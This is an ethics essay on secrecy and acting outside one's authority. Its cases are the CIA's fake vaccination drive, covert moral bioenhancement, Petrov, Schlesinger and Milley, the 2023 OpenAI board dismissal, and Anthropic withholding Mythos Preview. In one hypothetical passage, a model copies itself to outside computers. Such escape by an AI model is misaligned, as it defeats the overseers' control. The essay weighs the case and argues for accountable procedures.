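A rule that lets spies pose as vaccinators when the target is dangerous enough can work only if the people it affects don't know about it. If they knew, parents would have reason to suspect every vaccinator, and the people most worth hunting would refuse the injection. The rule's dependence on secrecy would be just as objectionable if the Guardian had never found out about the fake campaign in Abbottabad.

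Emergencies pose a difficulty for the publicity condition. Nearly every moral theory lets people break ordinary rules to prevent a disaster, and the philosopher Ben Eggleston argues that preventing one could sometimes require keeping the theory itself secret from some people. Michael Cholbi replies that people can agree openly, in advance, on when someone may depart from the usual rules, much as a constitution can let a president suspend some of its provisions in a crisis. That works for emergencies that somebody has foreseen, if people can check afterwards whether the emergency was real.

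Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, thinks that the usual objections to Sidgwick fail. An esoteric theory does not contradict itself, since a claim can be true even if some people should not believe it. The objection that deception is wrong in itself has little force against utilitarians, because they deny that it is. Cholbi's own objection is that any moral theory distributes benefits and burdens, and the people who bear a burden know things about its weight that nobody else can fully know. Planners who do not consult them therefore lack evidence about whether the burden is justified.

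Cholbi thinks that people can be wrong about their own burdens. Dickens's Scrooge finds ordinary generosity too demanding and barely notices what he demands of his clerk. An inquiry should start with people's testimony, but others can then show that it is mistaken.

A defender of secrecy could accept all this and still keep the theory hidden. The planners could ask people how heavy various burdens would be, then work out the rest among themselves. Cholbi answers that planners who admit they need people's judgment about burdens cannot reasonably ignore their views on everything else. This part of the argument is less convincing, since a patient who is the best judge of her pain may still be a poor judge of her treatment. But the need to ask people about burdens is enough to count against Abbottabad, because a vaccinator from Karachi could have told the CIA what would happen to her if her neighbours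 began to think she was a spy.

### Five conditions for public health measures

Public health officials often override what individuals want, for instance when they quarantine a traveller, so they have had to decide when this is acceptable. In 2002 the bioethicist James Childress and colleagues proposed five conditions that such a measure must meet. Allen and Selgelid (2017) set out and examine these conditions in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*. The table applies them to the fake vaccination drive in Abbottabad. The comparison is fair because the CIA relied on people's trust in health workers, even though it was not trying to improve anyone's health.

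| Condition | What it requires | The Abbottabad drive |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The measure will probably protect public health | The goal was a DNA sample, and the vaccine was cover |
| Proportionality | The probable benefits outweigh the moral costs | Doubtful once the costs include lost trust in other vaccinators |
| Necessity | No less troubling measure would achieve the goal | The CIA had other ways to watch the house, though perhaps none as conclusive |
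| Least infringement | Officials infringe people's rights and interests as little as possible | Parents and health workers took part without knowing why |
| Public justification | Officials explain the measure to the people affected and to the public | Impossible without ending the operation |

Allen and Selgelid argue that necessity and least infringement are the same condition. If paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment works as well as locking them up, locking them up is unnecessary and infringes their liberty more than it has to. Public justification is still a separate requirement. Childress and colleagues support it because officials who offer reasons treat citizens as equals, and because openness creates the trust and accountability that public health depends on.

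They require public justification only as far as possible, which leaves some room for delay. Officials might reasonably withhold the details of a quarantine for a few hours so that people do not flee. A programme that has to stay secret for ever is much harder to reconcile with this requirement.

### A proposal to improve people's morals in secret

The philosopher Parker Crutchfield has used the same conditions to defend a permanent secret. *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (Crutchfield, 2019) discusses drugs or other biological treatments that would make people behave more morally, perhaps by increasing empathy. No such treatment is safe and effective enough to use, and Crutchfield asks what would follow if one existed.

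In earlier work, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu fear that technology will make it ever easier for one person to kill enormous numbers of people, for instance with an engineered disease, and conclude that humanity needs moral improvement to survive. Crutchfield assumes that they are right, and that the treatment is safe, effective and necessary to prevent such a catastrophe. Crutchfield then argues that if the treatment ought to be compulsory, people ought to receive it without knowing. Crutchfield does not try to prove that it should be compulsory, and accepts that readers who find secret treatment intolerable may take that as a reason to reject compulsion.

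Crutchfield treats the programme as a public health measure because its purpose is to protect whole populations, and compares an open version with a secret one. Under an open programme, some people would refuse, leaving more potential killers untreated, and others would comply but be miserable. The state would have to fine, isolate or imprison those who refused, and rich people could buy their way out. A secret programme would need no penalties, because people can't resist something they don't know about, and it would treat everyone alike.

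Crutchfield admits that the open programme does better on transparency and solidarity, and probably on trust. Exposing the secret programme might even destabilise a society and its government, though Crutchfield replies that the catastrophe would do that too. Crutchfield ranks welfare, liberty, equality and fairness higher because they have been more central to moral and political philosophy. That is a weak reason, since philosophers may have written less about trust because most of them took it for granted.

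Alexander Zambrano objected that the state may restrict liberty for the sake of health only when it can identify the harm, knows how the harm would come about, and has direct evidence that it is imminent. Vague fears about the end of civilisation meet none of these tests. Crutchfield, in *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, answers that the tests would also rule out tobacco taxes, since lung cancer takes decades to develop, and quarantines for new diseases that nobody yet understands. This is a fair reply to such strict tests. But smokers know about the tobacco tax and can vote against it, so the examples support public measures under uncertainty rather than secret ones.

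Zambrano and Crutchfield also disagree about autonomy, the ability to govern oneself. Zambrano argues that people who know about the treatment can examine their new desires and decide whether to keep them. Crutchfield replies that if people could reject the effects so easily, the treatment would not work. He considers a person's desires authentic if she accepts them as her own, and he thinks she will accept them more readily if she doesn't know where they came from.

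Zambrano tests this by imagining an evil genius who secretly makes everyone *less* moral. The victims would accept their new desires too, so by Crutchfield's standard those desires would be authentic. Crutchfield accepts this, and argues that something outside us causes all our desires, as when a display of watermelons at the front of a shop makes a customer want one. Unlike the evil genius's victims, though, the customer can see what caused the desire. Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, points out that the standard would also make a brainwashed person's beliefs authentic, which seems a good reason to reject it.

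Austin-Eames does not claim to know which programme would be better, but thinks Crutchfield has compared the wrong things. Both programmes would lower the risk, so the question is how much more the secret one would lower it, not whether to choose secrecy or catastrophe. Austin-Eames imagines doctors in Britain secretly giving the COVID-19 vaccine to people who had come for a flu injection. Only about 3% of people there refused the vaccine in the summer of 2021, so the deception would have gained little, and it might have greatly damaged trust.

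Crutchfield could answer that a vaccine can protect a population even if a few people refuse it, but if one untreated person can cause a catastrophe, every refusal matters, and the people who refuse may be the most dangerous. This would be a strong reply if the secret programme reached everybody. Crutchfield suggests putting the drug in public water supplies, vaccines or the ventilation of public buildings, but admits that some people would still miss it. Crutchfield thinks most of them would lack the means to do much harm. That may be true of an isolated Amazonian tribe, but a biologist with her own well could also miss the drug, and she would have the means.

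Austin-Eames also argues that an open programme has an advantage over a secret one even if the secret never comes out. People who know about a compulsory treatment can refuse it and accept the penalty. They may decide that refusing is worth a fine or a prison sentence, whereas under a secret programme somebody else has made that decision for them.

### The cost of being found out

Crutchfield thinks that any individual or group could run the programme, not only a government, so it could be a unilateral action as well as a policy. A small group that went ahead would be relying on its own judgment of the danger, the drug, and how long it could keep the secret.

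People tend to be too hopeful about the last of these. Suppose that twenty people know about a programme, and that each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it each year. The secret would have about an 18% chance of coming out in the first year and about an 87% chance within ten years. Crutchfield's programme would have to treat each new generation of children, so it would need to run for much longer. Like Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret, it would succeed only if everyone stayed silent.

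The chance of discovery matters most when discovery would do great harm. Suppose a secret programme saves 100 lives, but its discovery would lead to 1,000 deaths because parents would stop trusting vaccines. The programme does more harm than good on average if the chance of discovery is above 10%. Discovery would probably also end the programme and any good it was still doing.

People who plan in secret can easily overlook this harm. They intend to succeed, so they may not think hard about failure, and they can't consult the people who would remind them to. The harm also falls mainly on others. After Abbottabad, the CIA faced some criticism and promised not to use vaccination programs in its operations again, while vaccinators elsewhere in Pakistan were killed and children went without vaccines. If AI safety researchers secretly sabotaged a project and were found out, companies would have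 reason to distrust all their other safety researchers, including those who had never heard of the plan.

Innocent people find it hard to clear themselves after an exposure like this. A Pakistani vaccinator could say she was not a spy, but Afridi's staff would have said the same, and they would have believed it. Crutchfield suggests that the doctors and nurses who gave the drug might not know they were giving it either. If parents learned that some vaccines had contained it, an honest nurse could not tell them whether their children's had.

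## Officials who took nuclear decisions into their own hands

The CIA officers behind the vaccination drive had authority from their own government, but not over the Pakistani parents they deceived. Three officials also reached the limits of their authority, or seemed to, when they faced the risk of nuclear war: Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, in 1983; James Schlesinger, President Nixon's defense secretary, in 1974; and General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American military officer, in 2020 and 2021. The record suggests that Petrov and Milley mostly did their jobs and that Schlesinger may have gone well beyond his, though admirers tend to describe all three as men who put conscience above office.

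### Petrov and the false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the alert as highly reliable. Petrov phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. No missiles arrived. A six-month investigation found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for a launch, according to Time. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up in a way that maximised the reflection from high clouds, perhaps for the first time since the system began operating a year earlier.

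Petrov's reasons are less certain because the evidence comes from interviews he gave years later. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, which seemed too good to be true, and that operators watching for missiles by other means had seen none. Five missiles also seemed too few for the all-out attack he had trained for. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian article, points out that his story changed. He said in some interviews that the rules forbade him to use the operators' reports, and in others that the reports helped him decide.

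Accounts also conflict on whether Petrov disobeyed orders. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), thought that protocol required him to report an attack. The BBC calls his decision a breach of his instructions but also reports Petrov's view that the decision was the duty officer's to make. According to the PIR Center article, he only had to pass the alert on, and a higher command centre would then compare it with other sensors. But nobody disputes that he told headquarters what he thought, and the computer had automatically sent the alarm up the chain anyway.

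He probably did not save the world single-handedly. At least three levels of command stood between his bunker and a decision, and Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. But some specialists think the leadership was so nervous that year that it might have struck back on a confirmed warning.

The hardest part of Petrov's conduct to defend is how certain he made his report sound. In 2013 he put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. If he was that unsure on the night, he should have told headquarters so. Commanders will prepare less if they hear "malfunction" than if they hear "possibly a malfunction", so by leaving out his doubt he made part of their decision for them.

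But he had grounds for more confidence than that. Suppose that an American attack had a one in 100,000 chance of happening on any given night, and that a new satellite system produced a convincing false alarm once in every thousand nights. An alarm would then be about a hundred times more likely to be false than real. The Americans had also had false warnings in 1979 and 1980, one of them after somebody ran an exercise tape on a warning computer. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that such errors were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control. Officers can provide that safeguard only if they judge whether a warning is real instead of passing on whatever the computer reports.

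### Schlesinger's instruction

In August 1974 Nixon was about to resign over the Watergate scandal, and people around him doubted his stability. Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying out any nuclear launch the president ordered. Axios' *First look* (2022), which previews a book by the journalist Garrett Graff, explains that Schlesinger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General George Brown, feared that a real emergency might arise or that somebody might use the military to distract from Nixon's troubles.

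Much of the evidence comes from Schlesinger. Two weeks after Nixon left office, the Washington Post reported that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had watched to make sure no orders to military units bypassed the normal chain of command. According to Pearls and Irritations, the historian Gil Troy suspects that Schlesinger leaked the story himself. The OSD Historical Office's *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, describes him telling reporters of a scheme to vet and possibly cancel orders from Nixon or the White House.

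An anonymous officer gave Graff some support for the story. He remembered seeing an order in Bavaria that no troops could deploy unless Kissinger co-signed. But he was recalling this almost fifty years later, and the order concerned troops rather than nuclear weapons. An essay on History News Network finds no evidence, apart from Schlesinger's remarks, that Nixon or his staff ever considered using the military to stay in power.

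Whether Schlesinger exceeded his authority depends on which version is correct. Orders normally pass from the president through the defense secretary to the commanders. If Schlesinger told commanders to accept orders only through that channel, he was doing his job, and he might have stopped a White House aide from issuing orders in the president's name. If he meant to cancel a genuine order from Nixon, he was taking a power that belonged to the president alone. Kissinger, as secretary of state, had no place in the military chain of command.

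Elliot Richardson, Schlesinger's predecessor at the Pentagon, had already resisted Nixon in another way. In October 1973, when Richardson was attorney general, Nixon ordered him to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, according to the OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*. Another official fired Cox that evening, but Richardson's resignation left Congress and the public free to respond, and they reacted furiously. Schlesinger could reply that a nuclear launch would have left them no time to respond.

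### Milley's calls to Beijing

In September 2021 a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported that Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had twice called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, because he feared what President Trump might do. A letter from the Office of Representative Donalds (2021) quotes the most damaging words that press reports of the book attributed to Milley: "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Senator Marco Rubio wanted President Biden to fire Milley, according to Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis*.

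Milley gave his own account in his opening statement at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021). He testified that the calls, on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021, followed intelligence that the Chinese feared an American attack. He said he was certain that Trump did not intend to attack, and that his task was to tell the Chinese so. He also said that civilian officials knew about both calls. Defense Secretary Mark Esper had directed the first. Eight people attended it, and Milley circulated a summary within half an hour. The Chinese asked for the second, which eleven people attended. Afterwards Milley told the secretary of state, the White House chief of staff and the acting defense secretary, Christopher Miller, about it.

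In *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, Milley gives a timeline with details that others could check. Esper gave his direction on 22 October, and an office under the defense secretary reviewed the talking points three days before the January call. Pentagon guidance already prioritized contacts between the two militaries, and Milley and Li had agreed in 2019 to speak every quarter. A Chinese military source later confirmed to the South China Morning Post that Beijing had worried about American provocation.

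Milley wrote the timeline after the scandal broke, so he had an interest in how it looked. But it names officials who could have contradicted him, and he offered the committee his emails and phone logs. The timeline is good evidence that he had authority to make the calls, though it doesn't establish everything he said on them. Trump complained that Milley had never told him about the calls, according to PBS's *Gen. Milley explains his calls with China over concerns about President Trump*. Even if that is true, the calls could still have been authorised, since Milley answered to Esper and Miller, both of whom Trump had appointed.

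The alleged promise to warn Li is different, because authority to reassure a rival that no attack is coming doesn't include authority to reveal one that the president has ordered. Task & Purpose reported that Milley told a House committee he would not tip off any enemy.

On the day of the second call, two days after a mob attacked the US Capitol, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, phoned Milley to ask whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. Milley (2021), in *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, recalls telling her that only the president could authorise a launch, but that he did not launch the weapons alone. Milley then went over the procedure with senior officers and told Miller about Pelosi's call. The procedure requires a conference, which the chairman joins as an adviser, to check that an order is genuine and discuss whether it is legal and proportionate.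 Milley acknowledged that the chairman has no command authority by law, and denied trying to insert himself into the chain of command.

Whether he did so depends on what he told those officers. He could properly remind them that the procedure included hearing his advice. If he had told them to wait for his approval, he would have claimed a veto the law does not give him.

| Official | What the office allowed | What would have exceeded it | Who could check him |
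|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | Reporting on warnings and, by his own account, judging them | Presenting a doubtful alarm as certainly false | Higher command centres with other sensors |
| Schlesinger | Passing on orders and confirming that they were genuine | Cancelling a genuine presidential order | Nixon, if he knew; Ford and Congress later |
| Milley | Advising the president, passing on orders, speaking to Li | Vetoing a launch, or promising Li a warning | Esper, Miller and their staffs; Congress later |

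### What a mandate adds

Petrov was in the bunker that night because it was his shift. He told the BBC that the Soviet Union was lucky he was there, since his colleagues were professional soldiers who would have raised the alarm. He may have been right about them, but the roster had one great advantage over a system of volunteers, which was that someone was assigned to judge the warning before anybody knew what it would be or how that person would interpret it.

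People who appoint themselves tend to be those who think the danger is greatest, which is how the unilateralist's curse arises. Filling the post by roster or appointment prevents this self-selection, even if the wisest person available isn't chosen.

Officials also have to answer for what they do. Petrov's superiors questioned him and reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook. Milley had to explain himself to committees of both houses of Congress. Gerald Ford, who succeeded Nixon, was furious when he learned of Schlesinger's scheme, which he thought undermined the presidency. He dismissed Schlesinger the following year, after their relations had soured further. An official who keeps the act secret escapes much of this accountability, and secrecy has other moral problems as well.

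### Being right and being in charge

None of this shows that an official should defer to a president with worse judgment. Estlund's argument is the best-known attempt to show why better judgment doesn't by itself give someone the right to decide.

Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* defines the two terms the argument relies on. A state is *legitimate* if it may issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. It has *authority* if its commands can create moral duties for the people it commands. Neither definition requires the commands to be wise.

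In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund argues that it is a fallacy to infer authority from expertise, because knowing what should be done does not settle who should decide it. Some further principle has to connect expertise to authority.

In an earlier paper, Estlund grants that if some people know what everyone ought to do together, there is a strong reason to give them the power to see that it happens. But he also requires that reasonable people could accept their claim to rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he rejects giving economists more votes on this ground, because some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, even if they do.

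Schlesinger is a good test case because he was an expert. He had directed strategic studies at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, and he probably understood nuclear war better than Nixon did. He also saw the president's decline more closely than voters could. Still, a citizen who had voted for Nixon in 1972 could reasonably have asked how anyone knew that Schlesinger was protecting the country rather than his own policies.

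Schlesinger had a constitutional option that did not depend on his judgment alone. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can transfer power from a president who is unable to do the job. As a cabinet member, Schlesinger could have raised his worries with colleagues who also knew Nixon and might have disagreed. The procedure would have been too slow to stop a launch order already on its way, but he was worried about Nixon's state over days or weeks.

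Estlund's argument applies much less to Petrov. Petrov was advising his superiors, so he did not need to claim that his expertise made him the boss. The same is true of Milley if his account is accurate. An official's job can include giving expert advice on a decision without including the authority to make it.

### Why procedures may decide better

Some people are not persuaded by arguments about consent and care about which arrangement prevents more disasters. They can accept authority on instrumental grounds, that people should follow someone's directions if they will do better that way than by relying on their own judgment.

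*Authority and Expertise* argues that experts often fail this test in politics. An expert's directions don't help people if reliably identifying those directions is as hard as weighing the reasons themselves. In a society with many outlooks, people would also choose different experts to follow. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, adds that many political decisions depend on complex questions about which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise.

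A missile crew in Montana can check an authentication code, but it cannot judge whether Nixon has lost his mind or Schlesinger is overreacting. If each crew followed whichever official it trusted most, the United States would have several nuclear policies at once, and neither its allies nor its enemies could tell which one it would carry out.

Private vetoes also do more harm as more people use them. If an order has to pass through ten officers, and each independently refuses legitimate orders 5% of the time, a legitimate order would fail about 40% of the time. An enemy who knew this might be more willing to risk a war.

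A critic can answer that wrongly refusing a nuclear launch order is usually far less bad than wrongly obeying one. That is a good reason to have more checks on launching than on most military acts. It supports a formal step for raising doubts, such as the decision conference, where lawyers and advisers raise them with the president at the same time and with the same facts. But it doesn't justify letting each officer add a secret check, because officers can't take account of checks they don't know about.

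Procedures can also fail. In 1983, one that simply passed the computer's assessment up the chain of command would have passed on a mistake. The instrumental case therefore favours procedures that people can question and correct, and it is weaker if nobody involved is free to disagree.

### The argument from emergency

If a bus driver faints, a passenger who grabs the wheel doesn't need to prove they have the authority to drive. The driver's authority existed to get people home safely, and nobody aboard would want the passenger to respect it while the bus left the road. More generally, everyone has some duty to prevent a disaster when they can, and offices and rules exist partly to serve that end. When staying within the limits of an office would let the disaster happen, the duty to prevent it can outweigh those limits.

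WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) quotes Petrov as saying, "I told myself I won't be the cause of World War III." He was ready to go to prison for his choice. If the rules really required him to endorse an alarm he thought false, avoiding a world war was a good reason to break them, and no sensible commander would want a duty officer to report a malfunction as an attack.

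But the bus is an easy case because everybody can see that the driver has fainted. A harder case is a passenger who grabs the wheel because she believes a bridge ahead is unsafe, when the driver, who crosses it daily, thinks it is sound. She may be an engineer, and she may be right, but she and the driver disagree about whether there is an emergency, and the others don't agree that there is one. If the exception covers her, it also covers a passenger who is just as sure that a sound bridge is unsafe, and who kills somebody by swerving.

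Schlesinger's case is more like the bridge case than the fainting case. Nixon had given no order to launch, and people could disagree about how likely he was to give a reckless one. Defending Schlesinger raises the question of whether every later defense secretary who privately finds a president unstable may do the same. Some of them will be wrong about the president or will simply dislike the president's policies. Time reported that historians brought up the Schlesinger story when an anonymous official wrote in 2018 of a "resistance" inside the Trump administration.

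Petrov set a good precedent if the practice for others to copy is giving an honest assessment. Warning systems would make fewer mistakes if every duty officer did that. But the systems would be more dangerous if every uneasy officer concealed alerts or claimed certainty he didn't have, because a real attack would sooner or later come during one of those officers' shifts. Milley's authorised calls set a harmless precedent. But a rule that generals may promise to warn an enemy of an attack would be disastrous, because no president could rely on the generals, and soldiers might die in an attack that the enemy was expecting.

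The case for an exception is therefore strongest when the danger is imminent and visible to others, nobody with authority can be reached in time, and the act does little more than stop the immediate harm. Even then, the person should hand control back and explain their actions. Governments can also reduce the need for improvised exceptions by issuing instructions in advance. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, on the day Ford took office he sent Schlesinger a memorandum putting into effect instructions, dating back to the Eisenhower administration, for using nuclear weapons in a national emergency. A president had issued these instructions, and a later president could withdraw them.

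### A researcher without a public office

An AI safety researcher who tests models for a company has a job somewhat like Petrov's. The company pays for a judgment about warnings, and the researcher owes it an honest one, even when a manager would prefer a different answer. The role includes reporting that a model is dangerous, refusing to sign a report that calls it safe, asking for the objection to be recorded, and admitting doubt. A researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance of serious harm but reports near certainty to stop the release has made a decision outside that role.

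Such a role gives authority only inside the company. The company may have no mandate to impose the risk on everyone else, but that would not give the researcher one. Estlund's argument applies to both the company and the researcher. Competent people disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, so the public cannot easily tell which experts to trust. A researcher who secretly disabled a project would be asking the public to accept an authority it had never had a chance to examine.

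Milley could defend his calls because he had sought direction first, other people had listened in, and he had circulated summaries. His experience suggests that a researcher who wants to warn counterparts at a rival company is in a much better position if they get a manager's approval to share the safety finding, and keep a record of it, than if they make a private promise to a friend there.

The emergency exception does cover some researchers. If a researcher sees a model copying itself to outside computers, can cut the connection, and can't reach anybody responsible, the researcher should cut it and report the act at once. Colleagues could then check the logs and restore the connection if it was a false alarm. But a researcher who expects a model now in training to become uncontrollable next year is like the passenger who distrusts the bridge. There is time to tell managers, directors or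 regulators, and the forecast is what they would dispute.

Those people may ignore the warning, and the researcher may turn out to be right. That possibility is a strong reason for companies to decide in advance who can halt a training run, what evidence they need, and who reviews the decision. A researcher with the power to halt a run would have a role like Petrov's, and one who lacks it can still press the company to create such a role.

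## AI companies that decide for everyone

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. In April 2026 Anthropic's leaders decided that their newest model was too dangerous to sell to the public, and chose about fifty organisations that could use it. In both cases a few people with authority inside a company acted on their private judgment, and the results affected far more people than had given them that authority.

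### The board's powers and its reasons

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later set up a business to raise money, but the nonprofit's board still controlled the business and could dismiss its chief executive. Investors had no vote on this, not even Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion. Under its charter, OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty, the obligation to put someone else's interests first, is to humanity.

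Having a duty to humanity does not mean having authority granted by humanity. The trustees of a hospital charity owe a duty to its patients, but the patients did not elect them. OpenAI's directors had the right to change the company's chief executive, but nobody outside the company had asked them to decide how the world should develop AI.

Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman on 17 November. Ilya Sutskever was the company's chief scientist, and the other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work there. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. A day later Fortune (2023) still called the reasons a mystery. It quoted the investor Ron Conway, who called the dismissal irresponsible and compared it to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985.

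The directors' reasons, as they later came out, were mostly about honesty, although many people had assumed that they had found a dangerous technology or wanted to slow the company down. In a 2024 interview, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025 in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, describes a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the three outside directors. He began the memo by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

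Other witnesses at the 2026 trial made similar complaints. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, said that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* adds that the directors were worried about Altman's undisclosed conflicts of interest. It also reports that Altman lied to one director by claiming that McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper implicitly criticizing OpenAI's approach to safety.

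Safety came into the dispute indirectly. Sutskever alleged in his memo that Altman had misled Murati about a colleague's opinion on the company's deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release. That complaint is about honesty, but directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot find out whether a model has had its safety review. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she had come to doubt whether the board was really overseeing the business, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI's next board, concluded in 2024 that trust had broken down and that the dismissal had not been about product safety or the pace of development.

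### How good the evidence was

Sutskever took most or all of the memo's screenshots from Murati. She had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap, why Altman had left an earlier job, and Sutskever repeated her account without asking Lightcap about it. He also wrote that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had essentially been fired from a previous company. He did not check this with Brockman, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. By the time he testified, he had come to think that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

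The four votes therefore carried less weight than they seemed to, because much of the evidence came from one person. The outside directors had some experience of their own, such as their surprise at ChatGPT's release. But Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Fortune (2023) also reported that two days after the dismissal, Murati, by then the interim chief executive, was among the executives pressing the board to take Altman back.

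### What the silence cost

The directors had a reason to keep their plans secret before the vote. Sutskever sent his memo by a form of disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. That reason no longer applied once the board had dismissed Altman. The directors may still have wanted to protect their sources or avoid a lawsuit, but they could have described what had happened to them personally. For example, they could have said whether Altman had told them about ChatGPT before its launch, and emails and minutes could have helped to settle the question.

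Instead, employees heard the other side first. McCauley testified that directors were receiving reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to say there had been an "evil coup". Within three days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned.

A full explanation might not have been enough. Many employees owned shares and expected to sell some soon at a high price. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she had signed only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to be even less committed to safety. More examples of Altman's dishonesty would not have eased that fear, because she needed to hear how the company would stay together without him, and the directors had no convincing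 plan.

Executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Logically she had a point, since a duty to humanity could require closing a dangerous company. But she was asking hundreds of people to accept losing their jobs for reasons the board had not told them. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that this was not such a case.

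### Control of OpenAI since 2023

D'Angelo kept his seat when a new board formed under Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors. A safety committee under the foundation can order the company to hold back a model.

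A small group still has the formal power to overrule the chief executive, but that power might mean little. Altman said on a podcast that the old board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure of its own. The remarks came up at the trial, California Insider reported. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI against Musk, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

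### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it available to most people. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the main reason was the model's skill at hacking. It could find flaws unknown to the software's makers in major operating systems and web browsers, and could then write code to exploit them without human help. This skill helps both people who repair software and people who attack it, and Anthropic wanted to give those who repair it a head start.

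It therefore offered the model to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. Billions of people depend on these organisations' software, so the benefit could spread far beyond the list. But a hospital with its own unusual system had no say in who was on the list, and several of the companies chosen were already among the richest in the world.

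No public body had required the restriction, and Anthropic noted in a footnote that its own safety policy hadn't required it either. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. A company with different leaders could have started selling the model on the same evidence.

The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, partly on security grounds, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. By June, Anthropic had invited about 150 more organisations anyway, as Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported.

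### Was the danger real?

Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that some security experts thought governments and banks had overreacted. A month without a catastrophe is weak evidence for that view, because attackers did not have Mythos. GPT-5.5 is better evidence, because this OpenAI model scored about as well as Mythos on many hacking tests and had caused no catastrophe since its launch.

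*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, since an attacker has to do both. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one scale and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both scored near the maximum on the easier tests. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on whole networks, Mythos Preview succeeded in three attempts out of ten, while every other model failed every time.

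The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just paid for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. Epoch AI concluded that the danger was more than hype, and that if everyone had the model, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks.

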